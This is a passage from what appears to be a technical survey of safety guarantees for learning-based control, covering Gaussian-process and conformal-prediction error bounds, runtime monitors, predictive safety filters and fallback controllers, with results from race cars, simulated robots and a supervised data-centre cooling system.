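The constraint applies to each step separately, and it holds only to the extent that the bell curves are accurate. Hewing and colleagues accept their approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees". To run within 20 milliseconds, the controller summarises the Gaussian process with ten points and calculates the variances along its previous plan. Using the previous plan also prevents the planner from shrinking its margins during a single optimisation. On the cars, the plans included no feedback, and the team tightened the constraints for only the first 20 steps to limit caution.

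They also set $\chi^2$ to 1, which guarantees only a 39% chance of staying on the track at each step. The real chance is higher, since many errors point away from the nearest edge. Beside a straight edge, a margin of one standard deviation gives an 84% chance.

Over 20 laps, the average lap time fell from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds and the average model error from 0.73 to 0.33. The original controller had several small collisions with the track boundary, while the new one drove much more consistently. The original had neither the learned correction nor the margins, so the test does not show how much the margins contributed.

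*Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger, 2017) reports simulations of the same kind of car. The controller without learning lost the track completely in 8 of 200 noisy runs. In the other 192, its average squared constraint violation was 0.065, compared with 0.0007 for a full Gaussian process and 0.0012 for the ten-point version. The full version took about 100 milliseconds to compute each plan, but only 30 were available. All the controllers used soft constraints.

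### Exploring with a guarantee

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, wanted a guarantee for the whole run: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never breaks a limit. Their method, SafeMPC, starts from a Gaussian process band $\beta\sigma$ that holds for all inputs. It then calculates an ellipsoid that contains the state after each step. Each new ellipsoid has to allow for an error of

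$$d = \beta\sigma(\bar z) + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\, l^2 + L_g\, l.$$

The first term is the band at the planned state and action $\bar z$. The other terms account for the physical model's curvature and for changes in the unknown part across an ellipsoid of radius $l$. A wide ellipsoid therefore makes the next one even wider, and a fixed feedback law counteracts this growth.

The last ellipsoid must lie inside a region in which a backup controller can keep the system. If the optimisation fails, SafeMPC follows the rest of its last plan and then switches to the backup controller. This lets Koller and colleagues prove safety without proving that a new plan always exists. The proof assumes a system without randomness, a known safe region and a valid limit on the complexity of the unknown function.

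The experiments did not meet all of these conditions. The team set $\beta$ to 2 instead of calculating it, the shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues later found unreliable. They also derived the safe region from the true equations of the simulated pendulum. SafeMPC explored best with a safety horizon of four steps. With one step it could barely leave the safe region, and with five the uncertainty at the end of the plan made it too cautious.

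*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the method and compares it with chance constraints like those of Hewing and colleagues. A simulated cart had to balance a pole while driving to a target near the end of its rail. SafeMPC planned a long trajectory for performance and a two-step tube back to the safe region, both starting with the same action. Each setting had 48 runs, and the costs include only the successful ones.

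| Performance horizon | Failures, chance constraints | Failures, SafeMPC | Cost, chance constraints | Cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With a short horizon, the chance-constrained controller took actions that became dangerous only after the end of the plan. With the longest horizon, it seems to have failed because the optimisation found no solution and the controller had no fallback. At that horizon, SafeMPC had no failures in 48 runs, with almost no loss in performance. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%, and the backup controller again relied on the true equations. The feedback gains stayed fixed because optimising them seemed numerically unstable and slow.

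### Guarantees that survive learning

In *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025) argue that ellipsoids calculated from linearised dynamics can still grow exponentially. They compute the shape of their tube beforehand, and only its size changes during planning. They measure distance with a contraction metric, under which a feedback law pulls any two trajectories together at a known rate. This feedback shrinks the tube, and the Gaussian process's error bound along the plan widens it.

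When the model is also updated during operation, a plan that was safe under the old model may not count as safe under the new one, because new data shifts the prediction and the new band need not lie inside the old one. Dubied and colleagues therefore keep several versions of the model and intersect their error bounds, so that an update never widens the tube. The planner can also combine the versions' predictions. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability, recursive feasibility, constraint satisfaction at all times and convergence to the target.

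They demonstrated the method on a simulated quadrotor affected by air currents near the ground. The method requires a suitable contraction metric, which may not exist for every system, and a known limit $B$ on the complexity of the unknown function. They suggest setting $B$ by estimating a lower bound from data and adding a margin, so the guarantee depends on an engineer's guess.

Computing time is a further obstacle. Summaries like the ten points in the race cars make a Gaussian process fast, but according to Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, no earlier fast approximation had an error band that holds for all inputs. They build the unknown function $g$ from a fixed set of sine and cosine waves and prove that, with high probability,

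$$|g(z) - \mu(z)| \le |g(z) - Pg(z)| + \beta\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for all } z,$$

where $Pg$ is the part of $g$ that the chosen waves can represent. Adding waves shrinks the first term but takes more computation. In a safe-exploration controller, this model explored about as well as a full Gaussian process and ran faster on large datasets. Its $\beta$ still requires a valid $B$, however many waves the model uses.

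## Conformal prediction when the controller changes the data

A Gaussian process band depends on a complexity bound $B$ that engineers can rarely justify. Conformal prediction instead sizes its intervals from the errors a model made on held-out data. Its coverage guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of errors, as long as new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones. A controller tends to violate that condition because its actions determine which cases come next.

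### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Engineers divide the recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set, and fit the model to the training set only.
2. For each of the $n$ calibration transitions, they compute a score $s_i$ that measures how wrong the prediction was. The simplest score is the absolute error.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the $k$-th as the threshold $q$:

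$$q = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

4. For a new state and action, the interval contains every outcome whose score would be at most $q$. With absolute errors, it extends $q$ on either side of the prediction.

For 90% coverage with 99 calibration transitions, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error of a reactor model is 0.08 degrees, every interval extends 0.08 degrees above and below the prediction.

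Cases are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. When the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it is one of the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no $k$-th score and the interval is infinite, so a finite interval needs $(n+1)\alpha \ge 1$. Guaranteeing 90% safety over 15 steps using a union bound takes a 99.33% interval at each step. That means $\alpha = 0.1/15 = 1/150$, which requires at least 149 calibration points. With exactly 149, the threshold is the largest error in the set, so a single bad measurement can determine the margin.

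The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 149 calibration points, there is a 5% chance of drawing a set whose intervals miss more than 2% of new cases, at least three times the intended rate.

### How the controller breaks the assumption

Suppose engineers have 1,000 calibration transitions from the reactor, 950 with mild cooling and 50 with strong cooling. The model's errors are below 0.05 degrees after mild cooling and between 0.1 and 0.2 degrees after strong cooling. A 90% interval extends less than 0.05 degrees on either side of the prediction. It has the right coverage for new transitions with the same mix of mild and strong cooling, but it never contains the outcome after strong cooling, so coverage is zero if the planner always chooses strong cooling.

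If the planner uses the interval to choose actions, it may favour regions where the interval is too narrow. Successive errors are also not independent, because each state results from the previous action.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues studied this problem in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022), using protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes a new one to test. They call it feedback covariate shift, meaning that the training data influence which inputs come next, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. They give autonomous driving as another example.

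Their remedy is to weight each calibration case by how much more common it is under the new distribution than under the old one. For a state-action pair $z$, the weight is

$$w(z) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(z)}{p_{\text{cal}}(z)}.$$

The threshold is now the smallest $q$ for which the cases with scores up to $q$ hold at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. The total includes the new case, whose score is treated as infinite. The general form of the method requires retraining the model with each case left out in turn. With a separate calibration set, the model is fixed and one set of weights is enough.

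In the reactor example, if the planner always chooses strong cooling, the 950 mild-cooling cases get zero weight. The 90% interval then depends only on the other 50 cases and correctly widens to between 0.1 and 0.2 degrees. But a 99.33% interval is infinite, because it needs at least 149 cases with nonzero weight and only 50 remain.

Fannjiang and colleagues prove that their method has the stated coverage under three conditions. The relation between inputs and outcomes must not change, any input that the new distribution can produce must also be possible under the original one, and the ratio $w$ must be known. The third condition is realistic in protein design, where the designers choose the formula that generates new proteins. It is harder to meet in control, because a controller chooses only its actions and the states also depend on the unknown dynamics. A planner that always returns the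 same action in the same state also has no density over actions.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to many rounds of feedback. It proves that a valid conformal set exists whenever the data have a joint probability density. Calculating the set requires knowing that density and evaluating it for every possible order of the observations, and 20 calibration cases plus one new case have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ orders. The paper's practical version corrects for only the last few rounds and assumes that the agent's rule for choosing inputs is known.

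In simulated protein design with a neural network, correcting for three or four rounds kept coverage at the target through all ten rounds, while standard conformal prediction and a one-round correction fell below it. Some of the intervals were infinite, which Prinster and colleagues could avoid by restricting how far the agent's choices moved away from the earlier data. They describe an underlying conflict between control, which changes the data, and statistics, which requires consistency.

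### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference avoids these conditions by correcting the intervals as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed $\alpha$ in the quantile formula with a value $\alpha_t$ that changes at every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With a target of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and so widens the next interval. Each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Whatever the data, the miss rate over $T$ steps satisfies

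$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. It holds even if a planner steers the system to where the model is wrong.

But this is only an average over time. Suppose 900 hits in a row during a quiet spell raise $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.55, so the method is now using intervals meant for 45% coverage. If the reactor then moves close to its limit, 100 consecutive misses can follow before $\alpha_t$ is back at 0.1, yet average coverage over the 1,000 steps is exactly 90%. The method also widens an interval only after a miss, which may already have caused a violation.

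Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal inference on forecasts of stock market volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the coverage of fixed intervals fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis, while adaptive intervals kept coverage close to 90% when measured over two-year windows. These forecasts did not influence the prices, but Prinster and colleagues ran a test in which a model chose its own training data over 70 rounds. They found that adaptive conformal inference lost coverage, while their weighted method kept it.

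The later paper *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage over shorter periods if coverage changes smoothly with $\alpha_t$. An earlier bound of this kind required a known amount of shift, data from a hidden Markov model and a predictor that is never refitted.

Strictly controlling the long-run average can make coverage at each moment worse. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that with a constant step size the threshold moves after every observation, so coverage keeps fluctuating even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. They count the steps on which the outcome falls inside either the algorithm's interval or an ideal interval, but not both. If the miss rate over $T$ steps only has to stay within about $1/\sqrt T$ of the target, this count can grow as slowly as $\sqrt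 T$, the same rate as for split conformal prediction. If the miss rate has to stay within about $1/T$, as under adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size, the count grows in proportion to $T$. The looser requirement suits a controller better because a safety margin has to be right at each moment.

### Weighted intervals inside the planner

In CP-SLS-MPC, the planner of Srinivasan and colleagues, weighted conformal prediction sets the size of the error regions, and the learned covariance $S$ sets their shape. For a planned state and action $(z_k, v_k)$, calibration transition $i$ gets the score and weight

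$$s_i = \sqrt{r_i^\top S(z_k,v_k)^{-1} r_i}, \qquad w_i = \rho^{\,d_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the model's error on that transition and $d_i$ is its distance from the planned point. The parameter $\rho$ was 0.97 for a simulated car and 0.8 for a simulated quadcopter, so a transition at a distance of 10 had a weight of 0.74 or 0.11. The new case has a weight of 1.

These weights do not estimate a ratio of probabilities. They express the assumption that the model makes similar errors at nearby points, and the guarantee weakens to the extent that this is wrong. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of the score at calibration point $i$ and $P_k$ the distribution at the planned point. The probability that the error falls inside its region is at least

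$$1-\alpha_k \;-\; \underbrace{2\sum_i \tilde w_i\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_i,P_k)}_{\text{distance to the calibration data}} \;-\; \underbrace{2\epsilon M_k}_{\text{size of the tube}},$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the weight as a share of the total and $M_k$ is the length of the tube's longest axis. The last term is there because the real state may be anywhere in the tube. Srinivasan and colleagues bound the coverage loss by assuming that the score distribution changes smoothly, with $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_i,P_k) \le \epsilon d_i$.

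Even a small $\epsilon$ can cause a loss larger than the chosen $\alpha_k$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the weighted average distance to the calibration points is 2, the loss is 0.04 per step, six times the intended failure probability of $0.1/15$. Over 15 steps, the guarantee falls from 90% to 30%, before subtracting any loss for the size of the tube. A smaller $\rho$ reduces the loss by concentrating the weight on nearby points, but the interval becomes infinite if the weights add up to less than 149.

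The smoothness assumption is also hard to justify. The theory is for a system without randomness, so once the model is trained, its error at a given state and action is a single number. If the errors at two points differ at all, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1. The assumption makes sense only if the errors are treated as random, for example over the choice of training data. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated $\epsilon$ for a toy example in which they had chosen the error distribution, but not for the car or the quadcopter.

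### What the simulations found

The team compared CP-SLS-MPC with plain MPC and with a version whose error bound was the same size everywhere. The horizon was 15 steps, and each setting had ten runs.

| Simulated system | Successes, plain MPC | Successes, fixed bound | Successes, CP-SLS-MPC | Planning time per step, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a familiar region | 10 | 10 | 10 | 53, 127 and 127 ms |
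| Car crossing an unfamiliar region | 8 | 9 | 10 | 54, 131 and 130 ms |
| Quadcopter near an unfamiliar region | 4 | not reported | 8 | 63 ms, not reported, 222 ms |

In the familiar region, more than 99.33% of the errors stayed inside their predicted regions, as intended. In the other two settings, the differences between the controllers could be due to chance. If the controllers were equally good, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.17 for the quadcopter (8 successes against 4) and 0.47 for the car (10 against 8), according to Fisher's exact test. One of the two quadcopter failures under CP-SLS-MPC was a numerical error without a collision. The car's ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

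In another test, the car drove entirely outside the training data, which came from two areas on either side of an obstacle. It started and finished in the gap between them, where its steering behaved differently. At first, before the controller had any local measurements, the model's errors fell outside their predicted regions. They moved back inside as the controller added new measurements to the calibration set, and did so faster when the initial set was smaller, because each new measurement counted for more. The car still reached its goal reliably despite the early loss of coverage.

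In a test with a circular gap in the training data, avoiding the gap helped more than measuring the prediction error there. A penalty on distance from the calibration points made the car take a longer route around most of the gap, and its average prediction error fell from 0.028 to 0.003.

Srinivasan and colleagues also took shortcuts that the guarantee does not cover. To save time, they ignored the error from linearising the network. Adding measurements from the current run can violate the assumption that the calibration data are independent of the new case. On the quadcopter, they mixed the learned covariance with a fixed matrix to make the controller less cautious. Planning for the quadcopter took more than four times the model's 50-millisecond time step, which is all the time the controller would have in real flight.

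### The guarantee over repeated planning

The 90% guarantee is for one 15-step plan. A controller that replans executes only the first action of each plan, so over $R$ plans Srinivasan and colleagues add up the failure probabilities of the $R$ first steps. At $0.1/15$ each, and with no loss from distribution shift, the probability of staying within the limits is at least

$$1 - \frac{R}{150}.$$

After 100 plans, this lower bound is 33%. After 150 plans, or 7.5 seconds of quadcopter flight at 50 milliseconds per step, it falls to zero. A bound of 90% over 10,000 plans, about eight minutes of flight, would require a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per plan and at least 99,999 calibration points.

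A lower bound of zero gives no information about how safe the system is. The sum covers the worst case, in which no two misses occur in the same run. If misses were independent, all the intervals would hold with a probability of 51% over 100 plans and 37% over 150. If misses came in clusters, the probability would be higher still. A miss can lead to a violation only if the error points towards a limit when the system is close to it. If one miss in 20 led to a violation, the probability of a violation over 100 plans would be at most 3.3%. This fraction would have to come from tests of the controller, because conformal prediction does not provide it.

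### Conformal bounds in a learned image representation

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of tube to a controller that works from camera images. One network turns the images into a short list of numbers, and a second predicts how these numbers change with each action. The method, SLS², uses split conformal prediction without distance weights to bound the prediction error, mark out a region that contains most of the calibration states, and set a cautious threshold for a classifier that recognises unsafe images. The planner has to keep the whole tube inside that region and on the safe side of the threshold.

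The team ran tests on three simulated tasks, with about 35 runs each. A two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a gripper had to move a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope over a bump. The planner in the columns marked "without a tube" had the same classifier and familiar region as SLS².

| Task | Safe, no constraints | Safe, constraints without a tube | Safe, SLS² | Safe and reached the goal, without a tube | Safe and reached the goal, SLS² |
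|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Cube | 0% | 31% | 94% | 28% | 94% |
| Rope | 54% | 69% | 100% | 61% | 89% |

The safety improvements on the cube and rope tasks are too large to be chance, so they are much stronger evidence for error margins than the quadcopter runs. Planning took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step on a powerful graphics card, while the recordings for these tasks have a step every 0.05 seconds. The team also moved a rope with two real robot arms, but that test did not use the tube or the safety constraints.

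The results do not confirm the stated probabilities. Nath and colleagues prove that the tube contains the real trajectory with the chosen probability if errors during control are exchangeable with the calibration errors. But the calibration data came from expert demonstrations, whereas the planner chooses its own actions during control. On the cube task, the arm tended to lift the cube high because of its training, and the constraint forced it to move differently. Keeping the planner inside the familiar region limits how far it departs from the data, but it can still favour the parts of that region where the model is least accurate.

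The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but the appendix says they come from the same demonstrations that trained the models. If training used any of the same transitions, the calibration errors would be too small. For the rope, the team allowed a failure probability of 0.4, so even if that applies to a whole plan, the guarantee is only 60%, compared with the observed 100%. The theorem covers only the tube, so mistakes by the image classifier are an additional risk.

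### Calibrating whole planning problems

Natraj and colleagues avoid the assumption about individual steps by treating a complete planning problem as one case. A problem consists of a starting state, a goal, a set of obstacles and a maximum number of steps. Its score is the largest gap between the predicted and real trajectories over every plan that solves the problem in the model:

$$R = \sup_{\text{plans}} \; \max_t \; \|x_t - \hat x_t\|.$$

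The planner uses the conformal threshold $q$ for these scores as its safety margin. It moves every obstacle boundary outwards by $q$ and shrinks the goal region by the same amount.

Under this definition, if $R$ is at most $q$, the margin is wide enough for every plan that solves the problem in the model, so it does not matter which one the planner picks. Only the problems have to be exchangeable, and the planner does not choose them. The drawback is that the margin must be wide enough for the worst plan, even if no sensible planner would choose it.

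Nobody can execute every plan, so Natraj and colleagues used ten for each of 100 calibration problems. This could underestimate the worst case, because the planner might find a plan with a larger gap. They tested the method on 100 new problems in which a simulated quadrotor moved in a vertical plane under random disturbances. The model was a neural network. Coverage was above the target at every level. When they raised the target from 30% to 90%, the share of plans that reached the goal without a collision rose from about 80% to 100%. Plans made without a margin succeeded about 55% of the time on the same problems.

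These percentages leave out problems for which the planner found no plan with the margin in place, and such problems became more common as the margin grew. The guarantee covers all problems taken together, so errors larger than the margin can be more common among the problems that get a plan. Suppose 10% of all problems have an error larger than the margin, and the planner finds a plan for 80% of problems. If it finds one for all the problems with large errors, the error exceeds the margin for 12.5% of its plans.

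The probability is also an average over problems. A method with a 90% guarantee could fail on every problem with a narrow passage if such problems make up a tenth of the total. The new problems must come from the same distribution as the calibration problems, so a warehouse with a new layout would need new calibration runs on the real robot. The theorem covers only one plan executed from start to finish. A controller that replans starts each new problem from a state its earlier actions produced, so the later problems are not independent draws from the calibration distribution.

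## Monitors, safety filters and fallback controllers

A safety margin works only while the real errors stay within the bound used to set it. Because that bound can be wrong, many controllers also run checks during operation. Some checks examine a plan before the controller executes it, and others compare the model's predictions with what happened. If a check fails, the controller changes the action or switches to a fallback controller, which is simpler, trusted and does not rely on the learned model.

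### Limits on the model's uncertainty

The simplest check rejects a plan if the model's epistemic uncertainty exceeds a limit at any step. Small uncertainties can still add up over a long plan, so a second limit applies to their sum.

Infoprop, the simulation method that separates model error from the system's own randomness, uses both limits. At each simulated step $k$ it computes an entropy $h_k$, which measures in bits how much the model's ignorance leaves open about the real next state. Frauenknecht and colleagues continue a simulation only while

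$$h_k \le \lambda_1 \;\text{ at every step} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k} h_k \le \lambda_2.$$

They reset both limits each time they retrain the model, separately for each state variable. The first limit, $\lambda_1$, is the 99th percentile of entropy among the recorded transitions. The second, $\lambda_2$, is 100 times the 1st percentile. Suppose these percentiles are 1 bit and 0.05 bits for the reactor's temperature, so that $\lambda_2$ is 5 bits. A simulation that loses 0.05 bits per step can then run for 100 steps, and one that loses 0.5 bits per step can run for 10. A single step above 1 bit ends the simulation.

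Experiments on the Mini Wheelbot, the unicycle robot mentioned earlier, suggest that models restricted in this way are useful on real hardware. In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used Infoprop to train a policy for the robot in a learned model, without a physics simulator. The first minute of data came from a person driving the robot with a joystick through an approximate MPC controller. The policy completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and reached its best performance after 11. It then averaged 0.5 metres per second, against 0.15 for the joystick-driven MPC controller, and had learned to slip through fast corners.

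This was a single training run, and the baseline was weak because nobody had designed a controller for this task before. The experiment also did not test safety, since training penalised crashes but nothing prevented them.

Neither of Infoprop's limits detects an error that all ensemble members share. The limits are also set relative to the model's uncertainty on its own data, so they identify predictions that are unusually uncertain for that model. A model that is uncertain about most of its data therefore gets looser limits.

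### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A shared error becomes visible once the controller acts and measures the result. *Acting upon Imagination* (Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica, 2021) describes four ways to use that measurement. Two of them compare the model's error on the last step with a reference, which is the model's usual error in one and its predicted uncertainty in the other. The other two simulate the rest of the plan again from the measured state. One checks whether the new forecast still matches the old one, and the other checks whether the expected reward has changed.

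Remonda and colleagues used these checks to save computation. Their controller follows its existing plan until a check fails, then replans. They report much less computation with no loss of performance. In a safety monitor, a failed check would trigger a fallback instead.

The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed errors. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an error exceeds three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed and the monitor checks 50 times a second, it gives a false alarm about every seven seconds even if the model is perfect. But a persistent bias of half a standard deviation sets off the alarm on only 0.6% of steps. Averaging the last 100 errors makes that bias obvious, because the average of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation ten times smaller, but collecting them takes two seconds.

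Another weakness of the forward-looking checks is that they simulate the rest of the plan in the same model. If the model is wrong about a region the system has not reached yet, the old and new forecasts contain the same error, so comparing them does not reveal it.

### When an alarm comes too late

Every check described so far performs worst when the model underestimates its error and the controller has not yet observed that error. Suppose a monitor watches the earlier reactor with limited cooling, whose controller assumed an error of at most 0.02 degrees when the real error was 0.1. At 2.3 degrees the controller does not cool, and the reactor reaches 2.76 degrees.

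The monitor now detects an error five times the stated bound and switches to full cooling. The temperature still rises through 2.81, 2.87 and 2.95 to 3.04, above the limit of 3. The alarm could not have come earlier, but full cooling can hold the reactor only at 2.5 degrees or below. If the same error had first appeared at 1.5 degrees, the alarm would have come at 1.8, and full cooling would have brought the temperature down.

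The switch therefore has to happen while the system is still in the terminal set, where the fallback controller can keep it within its limits. That guarantee must hold for the real system's errors, not only for those the learned model predicts, and it must not depend on whatever has just failed, such as the network or a sensor.

In some systems, a safety violation can suddenly become unavoidable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose body must stay below a certain height. If the robot jumps too hard, no action in mid-air can keep it below that height, so the controller has to limit the jump before the feet leave the ground.

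### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter tests each action before the system executes it. Another controller, often a policy that is still learning, proposes an action $a$. The filter then looks for a plan that starts as close to $a$ as possible and ends where a backup controller can take over:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \|a - u_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the tube staying within the limits and ending in the terminal set.}$$

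If $a$ can begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the system executes the closest action that can. When the reactor is at 2.3 degrees and the proposed action is no cooling, a filter with the correct error bound changes the action to 0.26 degrees of cooling, while a filter with the false bound of 0.02 leaves it unchanged.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, built such a filter, UPSi, from an ensemble. They added a constraint that keeps the whole tube where the ensemble is sufficiently certain. For a single state variable it reads

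$$\frac{\text{predicted noise variance}}{\text{predicted noise variance} + \text{variance of the disagreement}} \ge \xi.$$

With $\xi = 0.9$, the variance of the disagreement may be at most a ninth of the noise variance. The constraint therefore allows larger disagreements where the model predicts more noise.

The tube provably contains every state the real system can reach if the ensemble has no bias and does not understate the noise, as Infoprop assumes, and if bounds are known on the noise and on how sharply the dynamics can change. The tube allows for the noise but not for the ensemble's remaining disagreement, so the real system can leave the tube if the ensemble is biased. In a simulated cart-and-pole test where the necessary constants were known, the tube contained all 100,000 trajectories.

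The version tested as a filter does not keep the guarantee. It ignores the error from linearising the network, plans without feedback, and allows constraint violations but penalises them heavily. On the drone task, the tube covered only 40% of the predicted distribution. When the filter finds no solution, it follows the rest of its last plan. If that plan runs out, it executes the unfiltered action.

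Even so, this version caused fewer constraint violations during training than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter without a certainty constraint. The difference was larger on the cart and the drone than on the pendulum. This version's returns were similar to those of XMPSC and of two learning methods without a filter, MBPO and SAC. The table gives averages or ranges over eight training runs per task.

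| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps with no solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps with no solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Computing time per action, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.68 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi intervened more often than XMPSC and still found a solution more often. Many of its changes may have been tiny, because the filter picks the closest acceptable action. The present version takes ten seconds to compute each action, which is too slow for a real drone.

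### Learning the filter in advance

Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this delay by training the filter beforehand. A network maps the current state to a boundary in the space of possible actions. If the control policy's action falls on the wrong side, the filter moves it to the nearest point on the boundary.

The filter trains entirely in simulations with the learned model. It receives a reward for every step on which the system stays safe and the model's uncertainty stays low, and a large penalty when either condition fails. Another term penalizes it for forbidding more actions than necessary. The control policy then collects real data with the filter active, and the model retrains on the larger dataset. This expands the region where the model's uncertainty is low, so the next filter can be less strict.

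In the first test, a cart had to balance a pole while driving to a goal near the end of its track. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On this task and on a simulated walking robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than three other methods. PPO-Lagrangian limits failures only on average, and DH-RL learns a similar filter by interacting directly with the environment. The third, Infoprop-Dyna, earned higher rewards but has no safety mechanism. It uses both of Infoprop's stopping rules during training, so those rules alone did not keep the robots safe when they acted.

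The failure counts exclude failures in the initial data, which the team collected without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 steps of this data and the walking robot 4 million. With a physical robot, damage could happen while collecting it, unless suitable recordings already exist. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantee, because it learns from samples of what can go wrong.

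A check on five successive models of the cart supports its use of uncertainty. The team compared each model's predictions with the true dynamics on a grid of states and random actions. Wherever the model's uncertainty was within the limit, its one-step error was below 0.01, and the model was accurate over a considerably larger region than the limit allowed. The limit was therefore conservative in this four-dimensional system, at least on the two slices of the state space that the grid covered.

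### Switching when conditions look unfamiliar

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) tests a complete switching system on a simulated car that meets a pedestrian at a crossing. The car's own dynamics are known, and ten small networks predict where the pedestrian will go. While the networks' predictions roughly agree, the controller plans around their average. When their disagreement exceeds a threshold, the controller switches to a fallback that avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at a known maximum speed.

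The team set the threshold by conformal prediction, aiming for false alarms on about 4% of ordinary cases, and measured a rate of 4.4%. They then simulated a pedestrian who walks normally for 1.3 seconds and then runs straight at the car to force a collision. The monitor detected this behaviour 91.3% of the time, and the car avoided a collision in all its tests.

Two controllers without the switch, one using only the ensemble and one with conformal margins around its predictions, collided with the running pedestrian. A controller that always used the cautious fallback never collided, but it consistently failed to reach its goal. With ordinary pedestrians, the switching controller got past them in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the ensemble alone, so switching reduced success much less than always using the fallback did.

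The conformal guarantee limits only how often familiar behaviour exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm. It gives no bound on how often unfamiliar behaviour will exceed the threshold, because the calibration data contain no examples of it. The 91.3% figure was measured on one kind of unfamiliar behaviour.

False alarms also accumulate over time. In a second test, on Trajectron++, a larger prediction model, Contreras and colleagues flagged a whole trajectory if any of its steps exceeded the threshold. The target false-alarm rate was still about 4% per step, but the monitor flagged 13.9% of 6,230 ordinary trajectories. It missed 19 of 230 abnormal ones.

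Even a correct alarm must come early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, while a pedestrian runs towards it at 3 metres per second. The car needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop, and the pedestrian covers 6 metres in that time, so the gap must be at least 16 metres when braking begins. If the monitor first takes half a second to recognise the danger, the gap must be at least 22.5 metres at the start of that half second.

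### An industrial cooling system

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early industrial example. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to human operators in Google's data centres. The 2018 version controlled the cooling directly, under the operators' supervision.

ITWeb, a technology news site, quotes DeepMind's description of the control loop. Every five minutes, the AI system took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy consumption. It chose the actions predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It also discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen actions again before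 carrying them out.

The confidence check discards doubtful actions, but it misses a bad action to which the model wrongly assigns high confidence. The local controller can block such an action if it breaks a fixed limit. Neither check would catch one that stays within the limits but causes trouble later.

The five-minute cycle also makes checking easier, because even a filter that needs 26 seconds per action, the longest UPSi took on the simulated drone, would fit comfortably within it.

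### Deliberate interference

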